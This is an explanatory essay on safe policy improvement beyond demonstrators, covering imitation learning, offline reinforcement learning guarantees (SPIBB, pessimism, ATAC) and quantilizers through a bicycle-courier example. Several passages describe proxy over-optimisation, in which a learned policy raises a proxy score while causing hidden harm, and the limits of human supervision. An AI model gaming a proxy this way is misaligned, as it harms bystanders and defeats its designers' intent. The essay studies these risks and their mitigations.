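# How far a learned policy can safely exceed the demonstrators it was trained on

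## What it means to exceed a demonstrator, and to do so safely

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns a task from records of others doing it. Engineers have applied it to self-driving cars, helicopters and robot arms. It also describes the first stage of building a language model, where the model learns to predict the next word of text that people wrote. The people or machines recorded are called demonstrators, and the trained system sometimes does the task better than they do. To do better, it must, almost by definition, act differently from them. This is a practical problem for whoever deploys the system, because the records only show what happens when the demonstrators act in their usual ways.

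### Policies and imitators

A firm's bicycle couriers, who carry parcels across a town, can illustrate the basic terms. At each junction, a courier faces a state, which is a situation made up of the place, the weather, the traffic and the parcel in the bag. The courier picks an action, such as turning onto the main road. The action earns a reward, a number that measures how well things went, and leads to a new state at the next junction. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, in one state it might give a 72% chance of taking the main road, 27% the canal path and 1% the shopping arcade. The couriers' pooled habits make up the demonstrator policy.

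The simplest way to learn from the firm's log is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to imitate the couriers. An engineer adjusts the model to give the highest possible probability to the actions the couriers took in the recorded states. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy, which is the average over the log of minus the logarithm of that probability. Training doesn't use reward, so the log need not record whether the parcels arrived. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines the aim as losing as little reward as possible relative to the expert, who can be anyone, good or bad.

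*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that an imitator can do no better than its best demonstrator under three assumptions: the data are unlimited, the model is flexible enough to fit anything, and each of k experts is equally likely to have supplied the answer in any given situation. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the model gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. Because expected reward is linear in those probabilities, the imitator's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, which cannot exceed that of the best expert. If three couriers deliver 60, 70 and 80 per cent of their parcels on time, a perfect imitator of all three delivers 70 per cent on time.

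An imperfect copy can do worse. One wrong turn takes the imitator onto a street no courier ever rode, where it has no examples to follow, so it errs more often and drifts further. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) shows that in the worst case the lost reward grows with the square of the length of the task. But Foster and colleagues prove that training on the logarithmic measure above reduces this growth to linear, at least for an expert who follows one fixed rule throughout and always does the same thing in the same state.

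The weak point of the no-better-than-the-best proof is its assumption that each demonstrator is equally likely to have handled any given case. Suppose one courier delivers 90 per cent on time in the north of the town, which he knows, and 50 per cent in the south, while a colleague does the reverse. Over an even mix of trips, each manages 70 per cent. If each does 80 per cent of the riding in the familiar half, then most of the log for each half comes from the courier who knows it, and a perfect copy delivers 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent on time in both halves. It beats both couriers just by copying them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general condition for two experts, which is that, on average, whoever is more likely to have answered a question must also be the one who answers it better. Copying makes things worse where the people who say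 the most know the least, as Cunningham (2023) suggests of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*.

### Better than whom?

People who say that a system "exceeds" its demonstrators can mean three very different things: that it beats the average demonstrator, the best demonstrator, or every human alive.

Beating the average demonstrator is easy. Suppose a trip takes 20 minutes and three couriers guess 16, 22 and 25. Their errors average 3.7 minutes, but the average of their guesses, 21, is off by only one. The error of the average guess is never larger than the average error, so a policy that learns to output the average guess does at least as well as the average demonstrator. Here it also beats the best courier, but only by luck. If the guesses had been 19, 25 and 28, their average would have been off by four minutes and the best courier by one.

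Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" to mean that a learned policy's expected reward is higher than that of the best expert demonstrator. Cunningham adds a stricter version, in which the system has to beat whichever human is best on each question. Pooling specialists cannot meet this standard, because the pool contains nobody better than the best specialist on that question.

A policy can outperform all its demonstrators without outperforming people who never appear in its data. A chess model trained on weak players, for example, can beat all of them and still be weak by club standards. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a scale from Morris and colleagues that compares systems with people in general. A system is "competent" at a task if it outperforms more than 50 per cent of people, "expert" above 90, "virtuoso" above 99 and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone.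 The Go program AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but reaches none of these levels at any other task. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a higher bar for "superintelligence", which requires outperforming large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks.

On some tasks nothing can beat people, because people define the right answer. Cunningham's example is what a sentence means. When several things matter, there may be no single "better". For example, a courier who is faster than another but breaks more parcels isn't clearly better. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) addresses this by training the policy to aim to beat each demonstration by a margin on every performance measure.

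### Where the extra skill comes from

There are three sources of gain.

- Errors cancel: when couriers go wrong in different ways, the choice they most often make at a junction can be better than any one courier's riding, provided the imitator takes its most probable action instead of drawing one at random.
- Good pieces recombine: one courier's way through the north joins another's way through the south, and the whole is a trip that nobody has ridden.
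- The learner optimises against a signal that the demonstrators did not supply, such as a stopwatch, a proof checker or the final score of a game.

Researchers disagree about how far copying alone can take a model beyond its demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues say that cancelling errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, and Abreu and colleagues leave "skill discovery" out of their scheme. Silver and Sutton (2025) go further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, arguing that imitation by itself "has not and likely cannot" reach superhuman ability across many important topics, and that large gains need signals from the environment. Cunningham is more hopeful about copying, and suggests that a model with different assumptions might detect a cycle in astronomical records that no astronomer had noticed in the same data, but offers this as a hypothetical and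 knew of no clear case.

The outside signal matters most for safety because it can reward behavior that no demonstrator showed. For example, a reward based only on completion time favors any fast route, whereas choosing the majority action keeps the policy to things demonstrators do.

### What the demonstrators can vouch for

Here, a gain is safe when someone can use the demonstrators' own behaviour or judgement to limit the possible harm. This could mean three things, and arguments about safety often shift between them.

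The demonstrators may take such actions themselves. If couriers use the canal path every day, any harm this causes already occurs at a known rate that the town tolerates, and sending more couriers that way multiplies that harm.

A learned policy may reach situations its demonstrators have been in, but a series of ordinary actions can also lead to one that nobody has encountered. In chess, for example, the position is usually new by about the fifteenth move, even if every move was conventional.

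Or they may be able to judge the result. An experienced courier can look at a proposed route on a map and say whether it is sensible, even if nobody has ridden it. This lets a policy exceed its demonstrators by the most, since people often recognise good work that they could not have produced. Cunningham cites an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues in which a model trained on human ratings of summaries wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time, though the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters rewarded.

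Human judgement also has limits. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a model that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code. Its human supervisors cannot reliably tell whether the code does what they asked or is safe to run, so a model trained on their verdicts might learn to reproduce their mistakes. Silver and Sutton object to human judgement for nearly the opposite reason. They argue that a rater who scores an action before seeing its consequences puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on the system, which can never discover a strategy that the rater undervalues. They would instead reward measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutor or a person's report of how a cake tasted. Both objections seem right, but they are in tension. Approval by competent judges would justify trusting an unfamiliar action, but requiring that approval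 rules out good actions that the judges fail to appreciate.

### Measuring the distance

Most of the formal results limit how far a new policy may move from a base policy, meaning the policy that the engineer holds the learner close to. It can be the demonstrators' own policy or an imitator of it. Here the base policy is the couriers', at a single junction:

| Route | Couriers | New policy | Density ratio |
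|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 72% | 36% | 0.5 |
| Canal path | 27% | 54% | 2 |
| Shopping arcade | 1% | 10% | 10 |

The density ratio is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the base policy's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over the new policy's actions. Here it is 0.36 × ln 0.5 + 0.54 × ln 2 + 0.10 × ln 10, or about 0.355. It is zero when the two policies are identical.

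Because the KL divergence is an average, it can hide rare but large departures from the demonstrators. Suppose the couriers also cut across the railway line once in ten million trips, and the new policy does so once in a thousand. The density ratio is 10,000, but the contribution to the KL divergence is only 0.001 × ln 10,000, less than 0.01. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the whole distribution of the ratio, measuring, for any threshold N, the share of the new policy's choices whose density ratio is N or more. In the table that share is 64 per cent for N = 2, 10 per cent for N = 10 and zero for any larger N. The paper also proves that the share can never exceed the KL divergence divided by ln(N/e), where e is about 2.718. For N = 10 this bound is 27 per cent, while the true share is 10 per cent, so a small KL divergence does limit how often large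 ratios occur, though loosely.

Coverage is how well the data represent the situations and actions that a new policy would produce. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures it by the largest density ratio of the new policy to the data, over all combinations of state and action. Lower values mean better coverage, and a value of 1 means that the data came from the new policy itself. At the couriers' junction, a policy of always taking the canal path scores 1/0.27, about 3.7, and a policy of always taking the arcade scores 100.

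Poor coverage does damage because a bad option that was tried only a few times can look good by luck. In an example from Rashidinejad and colleagues, one option always gives a reward of 1/2, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. The log consists almost entirely of the first option. But if it also contains a single trial of another option, and that trial happened to give 1, that option's recorded average is 1. A learner that picks the highest recorded average will switch to that option and get half the reward on average.

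The true reward is what the designers want, here prompt deliveries with no one hurt. The proxy reward is the imperfect measure of it that the learner is given, here minutes saved compared with the main road. A hidden cost is harm that the proxy leaves out. Suppose the canal path saves two minutes and the arcade four, a minute is worth 50 cents, and each ride through the arcade does an average of €5 of damage to shoppers. The couriers save 0.58 minutes per trip and the new policy saves 1.48, about two and a half times as much. The hidden cost rises tenfold, from 5 cents a trip to 50, in proportion to the arcade's density ratio. After subtracting that cost, both policies are worth 24 cents a trip more than the main road.

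Always taking the canal path would be worth €1 a trip. Always taking the arcade gives the best possible proxy score, four minutes, but loses €3 a trip. Over-optimisation means pushing the proxy up until the true reward falls.

### Theorems, experiments and track records

A theorem holds in every case that meets its assumptions, even untested ones, but guarantees nothing where they fail. Checking the assumptions is usually the hard part. Zhang and colleagues assume that every expert has a response to every position. They acknowledge that this fails in real chess, where most midgame positions are unique. As evidence that their result might still apply there, they offer a plot suggesting that their model represents similar positions similarly, but this doesn't extend the proof to real chess.

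In an experiment, researchers can know the true reward, so they can measure a gain or a harm directly and change one thing at a time. But they can't be sure that the set-up resembles the case they care about. Burns and colleagues use a small language model in place of a human supervisor and a large one in place of a superhuman student, and they score the student against correct labels that real supervisors of such a system would lack. They also note that future models may be far better at imitating human errors than today's large models are at imitating the errors of small models. And they point out that the training text of today's large models already includes human-level work on these tasks, which may make good performance unusually easy to draw out.

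The record of a deployed system shows how it performed with real stakes and at real scale. AlphaGo's wins, for example, show that a program first trained on human games can surpass every human player. But a record usually covers one run with no comparison group, so it can't show how often a similar system would have gone wrong. Hospital records also don't show how the same patient would have fared on a different drug.

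## What is proved about improving on recorded behaviour

Suppose the courier firm's log records the true reward, and its only limitation is that it is finite. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed record of past behaviour like this one to search for a high-reward policy without trying anything out. Its theorems are of two kinds that are easy to confuse. Some limit how much worse the new policy can be than the demonstrators, and others limit how much worse it can be than the best possible policy.

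### Whose states count

Most of these theorems discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent, a reward two steps away for 81 per cent, and so on. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, so the effective horizon is about ten steps. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total reward. The advantage of an action is the change in value if the rider takes that action once instead of doing what the couriers usually do, then carries on as they would.

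Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what people now call the performance difference lemma:

value of new policy − value of old policy = 1/(1 − γ) × average advantage of the new policy's actions

The advantages are measured against the couriers' policy but averaged over the states that the new policy visits. If the new policy rides the first few steps of a trip and the couriers finish it, then giving the new policy one more step changes the expected reward by the average advantage of its action at that step, taken over the states it may have reached by then. Adding up these changes over every step gives the total difference in expected reward between the two policies.

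This is why departing from the recorded behaviour is dangerous. Suppose the couriers pass a certain towpath gate on 1 per cent of their trips. Two lucky rides in the log make a left turn there look three minutes faster, when it is actually ten minutes slower. If a new policy turned left at the gate but otherwise rode like the couriers, the mistake would add 0.1 minutes per trip on average. But a policy that treats the left turn as a shortcut will route more trips through the gate. If it reaches the gate on half of its trips, the same mistake adds an average of five minutes per trip.

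The error also spreads to earlier states, because learners usually compute the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. An overrated gate therefore raises the estimated value of every junction on the way there. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes two common remedies. One keeps the policy close to actions that the data support, and the other lowers the estimated value of actions that they don't.

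### Copying where the log is thin

The clearest version of staying close to the data comes from Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. Their algorithm, SPIBB, needs the log and also the policy that produced it, which they call the baseline. It works like this:

1. Count how many times each pair of state and action occurs in the log.
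2. Estimate from the log where each action leads and what reward it earns.
3. Mark every pair with fewer than N examples. For these pairs, copy the baseline's probability exactly.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value. Recompute the values under this new policy, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues give an example of step 4 for a single state:

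| Action | Estimated value | Baseline | Enough examples? | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | No | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 30% | Yes | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 20% | No | 20% | 20% |

A learner with no safeguard would always take action 4, even though that action might only look good because of a few lucky examples. SPIBB keeps the probability of action 4 at 20 per cent and moves probability from action 2 to action 3, which raises the average estimated value from 2.6 to 3.0. The looser variant, which may reduce the probability of a marked action but not increase it, reaches 3.2. It mostly did better than SPIBB in tests, but the safety proof doesn't cover it.

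Even with a big log, a learner still needs constraints, because demonstrators take some actions so rarely that the log holds only one or two examples of them. Laroche and colleagues give this as the reason an unconstrained learner sometimes produced terrible policies in a grid of just 25 squares, even from very large datasets.

### How large the guarantee is

The safety theorem for SPIBB says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value of the new policy is at least the baseline's value minus ζ, where

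ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) × √[(2/N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)] − estimated gain

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and every policy's value lies between −V_max and V_max. The estimated gain is the improvement predicted from the log.

For a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9, N = 1,000 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the logarithm is ln(1,638,400), about 14.3. The square root is then about 0.169, and multiplying it by 4V_max/(1 − 0.9) = 40 V_max gives about 6.8 V_max. The values of two policies can differ by at most 2 V_max. Even if the gain predicted from the recorded data were that large, ζ would still be about 4.8 V_max, so the theorem would not rule out any possible loss.

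Ignoring any estimated gain, the first term falls to 2 V_max only at about 11,400 examples of each pair the learner may change, and to a tenth of V_max at about 4.6 million. Laroche and colleagues suspect that one step of their proof is too loose by a factor of two, but they haven't proved the tighter version. Even that version would give 3.4 V_max, which is more than any policy could lose.

In practice, people choose N by trial. Laroche and colleagues used N = 10 on random test problems with 50 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. For these values, again with a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives an error bound of about 236 V_max. The algorithm did far better than that in the tests. The theorem is a good argument for the design because it shows that the error bound shrinks as N grows, but the algorithm's reliability at N = 10 has been shown only by experiment.

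Much of the looseness comes from the term 2^S, which allows for an action that could lead to any state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by treating each move as a series of yes-or-no questions: did the rider end up at the first junction, and if not, at the second, and so on. Each question has only two answers, so its probabilities are easier to estimate, and the learner can use the same log and algorithm as before. The number of examples needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to the number of states.

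This helps a lot in large problems but very little in small ones. In the ten-state problem, it lowers 6.8 V_max to 6.3 V_max. With 100 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, a 10 per cent chance of failure and a permitted loss of a tenth of V_max, the older formula requires about 100 million examples per pair and the new one about 21 million. A further refinement lowers this number again, but it is still more than 10 million, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible in practice.

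Most improvements in more recent work come from additional assumptions. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known relations between the probabilities of different moves, so examples of one move can help estimate the probability of another. For instance, if rain is known to slow every street by the same proportion, the firm needn't learn its effect on each street separately.

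The SPIBB theorem bounds only the average reward over trips, so a policy could satisfy it and still have a few disastrous rides. To address this, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield that removes any action the learner can't show to be safe. The designers specify which states are unsafe, and the shield estimates from the log which actions lead to them. The shield guarantees safety with high probability. In their experiments it also improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce.

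### Smaller steps and unknown demonstrators

For each action in a state, SPIBB either copies the baseline policy's probability or lets the learner change it freely. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead limits the total change in each state. The learner multiplies each change in probability by the uncertainty about that action, and the sum must stay below a limit ε. It can therefore change an action's probability more when the action is well recorded.

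Two theorems address when a learned policy can safely depart from the baseline recorded in a log. One requires the new policy to choose actions that are at least as good on average, by the log's estimates, as the baseline's actions in every state. The other drops that requirement but assumes that uncertainty can't grow too much from one step to the next. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) show in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that this assumption is false in general. If an action leads to n states with equal probability, the log's examples of that action are split among them, and the uncertainty at each state is on average at least √n times as large as the uncertainty about the original action. When the discount factor is above about 0.71, two such states are enough to break the assumption. They also tested random problems and found no case with a discount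 factor above 0.6 where the assumption held throughout.

Scholl and colleagues then repair the theorem that does require better actions. They estimate an action's value by averaging the total rewards that followed it in the log. If those totals are independent of each other, then with probability 1 − δ the loss is at most ε × G_max/(1 − γ), where G_max is an upper bound on the total reward of a single trip. The bound on the loss has no 2^S term because the learner only has to estimate how well the baseline does after each action, not model where every action leads.

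In the ten-state problem with 1,000 examples of every state-action pair, the uncertainty about each action is about 0.12. Switching completely from one action to another in every state uses a budget of 0.24, which gives a bound on the loss of 2.4 G_max, again more than the largest loss that could occur. Moving only a tenth of the probability lowers the bound to 0.24 G_max, which does rule out some losses. But the possible gain shrinks in roughly the same proportion, so smaller steps limit the possible loss without making an improvement more certain. Scholl and colleagues likewise conclude that the bounds only become useful with "huge amounts of data".

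All of this assumes that the engineer has the baseline policy. This is realistic when the demonstrator was an earlier computer program. With human demonstrators there is usually only a log, and the engineer has to estimate the policy from the frequencies in it. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, prove that a safety guarantee survives this, at the price of an extra possible loss of

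2R_max/(1 − γ) × √[(3 × S × A + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2 × number of trips)]

where R_max is the largest reward for one step and the extra chance of failure is 2δ′. For 10 states, 4 actions, 1,000 recorded trips and 5 per cent extra risk, this is about 5.2 R_max, or half of V_max if V_max is as large as it can be.

A more cautious setting of N doesn't reduce this term. Simão and colleagues point out that if it did, one could take an empty log, pretend it came from a perfect policy, and get a guarantee of performing as well as that policy, which would be absurd. The term also depends on the number of trips rather than the number of recorded steps, because steps within a trip aren't independent. For example, a few very long trips might all have begun with the same unusual turn.

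### Testing whole policies

A different approach is to list candidate policies and test each one against the log. *SNPL* (2025) does this when a policy has to do well on several measures at once. It computes a lower limit on each candidate's improvement for each measure, keeps the candidates whose lower limits are all above zero, and picks the one with the best estimated result. If none passes, it returns the baseline. The best of many candidates will usually look better than it is, because the same data is used to choose and judge it. The method therefore adds random noise to the comparison, which limits how much the choice can depend on chance patterns in the data, and corrects the lower limits accordingly.

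This kind of test is easy to trust because it falls back on the baseline. But one common way of running it, reweighting recorded trips by how likely the new policy would have been to make them compared with the couriers, works badly when trips are long. If the new policy is twice as likely as the couriers to take each of ten turns, the whole trip gets a weight of 2^10, or 1,024, and a handful of recorded trips will determine the result. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data such methods need grows exponentially with the length of the task.

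### Pessimism

Pessimism means valuing each option by the worst estimate consistent with the data. The learner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each option's estimate in the log and picks the option with the highest score. In the earlier example, one option always pays 1/2 and its rival happened to pay 1 on its only recorded trial. With a standard 95 per cent limit on the error, the penalty after one trial is 1.36, so the rival scores −0.36 and the learner ignores it. An option that averaged 0.7 over 100 trials would have a penalty of only 0.14 and score 0.56, which is above 1/2, so the learner would rightly switch to it.

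Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why this works over many steps. Call the error at a state and action the true value minus the estimated one. They show that, apart from any failure of optimisation, the learner's loss compared with the best policy is

sum of errors along the best policy's path − sum of errors along the learner's own path

An ordinary learner favours actions whose values it overestimates. The errors along its own path (true value minus estimate) are therefore negative, and subtracting them increases the loss. If the learner subtracts from every estimate a penalty at least as large as the possible mistake, no estimate is too high, so every error lies between zero and twice the penalty. Its own path then can't add to the loss, which is at most twice the total penalty along the *best* policy's path.

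So pessimism changes which states matter. In the performance difference lemma, the comparison depends on the states the new policy visits, which may be ones that nobody has recorded. With pessimism, it is enough for the log to cover the policy one wants to compete with, even if the rest of the town is poorly recorded. The argument also works for comparisons with other policies, including the couriers' own. Their path is the best recorded, so a pessimistic learner can't do much worse than they do.

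Jin and colleagues prove that, at least for problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task. They assume that, given the recorded state and action, the outcome follows the same probabilities that the new policy will face, but they assume nothing about how the demonstrators chose their actions. The assumption about outcomes fails if a courier only takes the canal path when she can see that it's empty and the log doesn't record crowds. The path will then look faster than it is for a policy that can't see crowds, and a larger log won't correct this.

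A learner needs more data when the log covers the target policy poorly. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that a pessimistic learner's loss usually shrinks in proportion to the square root of C/N, where N is now the size of the whole log and C is the largest density ratio of the target policy to the data. C was 3.7 for always taking the canal path and 100 for always taking the arcade, so learning the arcade policy to the same accuracy takes about 27 times as much data. When the log comes almost entirely from experts, the loss shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/N.

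Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar bound for improving on the demonstrators. The possible loss in their bound grows with the square root of the average density ratio in the states the new policy is predicted to visit. That square root is 1.5 for the mixed policy in the earlier table of routes, 1.9 for always taking the canal and 10 for always taking the arcade.

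Pessimism can still fail if the penalties are too large. Laroche and colleagues tested a method that maximises reward in the worst case consistent with the data. In their grid, the learned policy stayed in the middle, where the log had the most examples, and never reached the goal.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by being pessimistic about the *difference* between the new policy and the demonstrators. Their algorithm, ATAC, is a game in which one player proposes a policy and the other, the critic, assigns values to actions. The critic chooses values that make the policy look as bad as possible compared with the recorded actions, but incurs a penalty if those values conflict with the data.

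The new policy is provably no worse than the demonstrators. If the policy player copies the demonstrators, its score is zero under any valuation, so it can always guarantee a score of at least zero. The policy it chooses must therefore score at least zero against every valuation the critic could pick, including the correct one. Under the correct valuation, the score is the real improvement multiplied by a positive constant. This follows from the performance difference lemma with the two policies swapped, so that the average is over the demonstrators' states, which are the ones in the log.

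ATAC's guarantee that the learned policy will do at least as well as the demonstrators holds for any size of the critic's penalty, whereas most methods lose their guarantee if the degree of caution is set wrongly. With a well-chosen penalty, ATAC also performs nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover. But the proof assumes that the set of policies includes the demonstrators' and that the set of value functions includes the correct one. With a finite log, the improvement is guaranteed only up to a sampling error.

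### Stitching

The most striking gains come from joining parts of different trips. Suppose the log holds two trips from the depot to a customer, both over the same bridge:

| | Depot to bridge | Bridge to customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Trip 2 | 14 minutes | 6 minutes | 20 minutes |

An offline learner works backwards, first finding the fastest recorded route onward from the bridge, which takes 6 minutes, and then the fastest recorded route to it, which takes 4. It combines them into a 10-minute trip, half as long as any in the log. A perfect imitator would choose at random among the recorded routes for each half. A quarter of its trips would take 10 minutes, half would take 20 and a quarter would take 30, so it would average 20 minutes, the same as the couriers.

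With ten stages and two equally common choices at each, a courier would make all ten best choices only once in 1,024 trips. But the density ratio for each state and action is still only 2, because the best choice at any one stage appears in half the trips. This is why the coverage theorems can give much stronger guarantees than a test that reweights whole trips.

Combining the two trips works only if the bridge is really the same state in both. If the first rider reached it in four minutes by sprinting, and was then too tired to ride the second half in six, the ten-minute trip is impossible. The log would have to record tiredness as part of the state, and the two trips would then no longer share a state at the bridge. The engineer can't check this with any theorem in this field, because all of them assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant.

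### When this beats copying

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares the two approaches given the same amount of data. It shows that offline reinforcement learning can do better than copying, even when all the data come from experts, if the choice of action matters a lot in a few critical states and hardly at all elsewhere. This is because a learner that sees rewards can find out which deviations from the expert matter, whereas copying treats them all as equally bad. The paper also shows that, on long tasks, offline reinforcement learning with enough varied, mediocre data can beat copying experts, because the mediocre data include mistakes and recoveries.

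It is also harder to improve safely on good demonstrators, because a learned policy has little room to do better and a lot of room to do worse. In the random test problems of Laroche and colleagues, learners with no special safeguard safely improved on a poor baseline, but when the baseline was near-optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms avoided serious losses in their worst runs.

### Limits that no method can escape

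Some problems can't be solved from a log, however clever the learner. Suppose a delivery route has 20 junctions with four exits each, and only one exit at each junction leads onward while the others end the trip. Couriers who choose at random would complete the route about once in a trillion trips, so nobody could learn the last few turns from a log of realistic size. If couriers take the right exit 90 per cent of the time, they complete 12 per cent of their trips, and the log contains many successful examples. Zang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Prior Representation Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, summarise proofs that if whoever collects the data knows nothing about the task, getting close to the best policy can take an amount of data exponential in the number of states, but that data from a well-designed policy can make the problem manageable.

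Good coverage isn't always enough either. Real problems have too many states to count, so a learner has to generalise from the states in the log to similar ones. In *What Are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) study the case where the value of every policy is a weighted sum of known features and the data cover all those features well. They prove that even then, estimating the value of one given policy can take an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

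In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) assume a stronger kind of coverage, which limits the density ratio of every possible policy, and a set of candidate value functions that includes the correct one. They prove that a learner can still need an amount of data that grows with the number of states. This is impractical in large problems, so positive results for them have to assume something more about how values or states are related.

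These results limit how much a learner can improve on the demonstrators. In hard problems, a guarantee of improvement may not hold, though the learner can still roughly match the demonstrators by copying them.

### Beating an expert without seeing the reward

So far the log has included rewards. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, show that a learner can sometimes beat an expert without seeing any. They assume that the true reward is a weighted average of known features, such as punctuality and intact parcels. The weights are unknown, but none is negative, so more of any feature is never worse. The learner also needs to be given, or be able to estimate, where each action leads.

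The learner then chooses the policy that improves most on the expert under the least favourable weights. Suppose the couriers score 0.70 for punctuality and 0.90 for intact parcels. A policy that scores 0.75 and 0.95 is better by 0.05 whatever the weights are, so the learner can adopt it even if the firm's priorities are unknown. A policy that scores 0.95 and 0.80 might be better still, but it would be worse for a firm that cares mainly about breakages, so the learner rejects it.

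Apart from estimation error, the learned policy can't be worse than the expert, because matching the expert's scores is always an option. It's strictly better whenever some policy, or random mixture of policies, beats the expert on every feature. If the expert makes the best possible trade-off between the features, the learned policy can only match the expert.

The list of features therefore has to be complete. If the firm leaves out shoppers' safety, a policy that rides through the arcade can beat the couriers on both punctuality and intact parcels. It would then count as a proven improvement under every weighting of those two features, because neither measures shoppers' safety.

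## What is proved about quantilizers

Every method described so far works only if the log or the list of features includes everything that matters. Quantilizers are meant for cases where something that matters is missing. An engineer who uses one doesn't have to know what the hidden harm is or which actions cause it, but does have to assume something about how much of it the demonstrators cause on average.

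Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in a 2016 paper while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. MIRI's summary of the paper, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

### Drawing from the top fraction

A q-quantilizer needs a base policy, a proxy reward and a number q between 0 and 1. It works like this:

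1. Rank the base policy's actions by proxy reward.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until they make up a share q of the base policy's probability. If the last action overshoots, keep only part of its probability.
3. Draw one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probability kept.

When q = 1, a quantilizer copies the demonstrators. As q approaches zero, it comes to choose only the highest-scoring action they ever take.

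The arcade ranks first at the couriers' junction, followed by the canal path and then the main road. The top half of the couriers' probability consists of the arcade's 1 per cent, the canal path's 27 per cent and 22 of the main road's 72 per cent. Doubling these gives the row for q = 0.5 below. The money columns are in cents per trip. As before, a minute is worth 50 cents and a ride through the arcade does €5 of damage.

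| q | Main road | Canal path | Arcade | Time saved | Hidden cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying) | 72% | 27% | 1% | 29 | 5 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 54% | 2% | 58 | 10 | 48 |
| 0.28 | 0% | 96.4% | 3.6% | 104 | 18 | 86 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 110 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 200 | 500 | −300 |

The safety theorem takes a few lines to prove. Let D(a) be the base policy's probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's, and c(a) the hidden cost, which is never negative. The quantilizer keeps at most D(a) of any action's probability, then divides what it has kept by q so that the total is 1. So Q(a) can't be larger than D(a)/q. Multiplying by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

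Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the base policy's. A 0.1-quantilizer's hidden cost is therefore at most ten times the demonstrators', and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most a hundred times. The cost reaches this limit in every row of the table because the highest-ranked action does all the damage.

The theorem limits a quantilizer's chance of doing something extreme to 1/q times the demonstrators' chance. An introductory post, *Explained simply quantilizers*, concludes that the quantilizer's chance is minuscule, but the theorem guarantees this only if the demonstrators' chance is tiny.

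### The adversary

Taylor's optimality theorem gives a reason to prefer quantilizers to other policies that stay fairly close to the demonstrators. Suppose an adversary sees the new policy and then chooses which actions carry the hidden cost, subject to the demonstrators' average cost being a fixed amount k. The adversary does the most harm by putting the entire cost on the action whose probability the new policy raises by the largest factor. If the demonstrators take that action with probability D(a), each use of it can cost k/D(a). The worst-case expected hidden cost of any policy is therefore k times its largest density ratio, which is the largest factor by which it raises any action's probability relative to the demonstrators.

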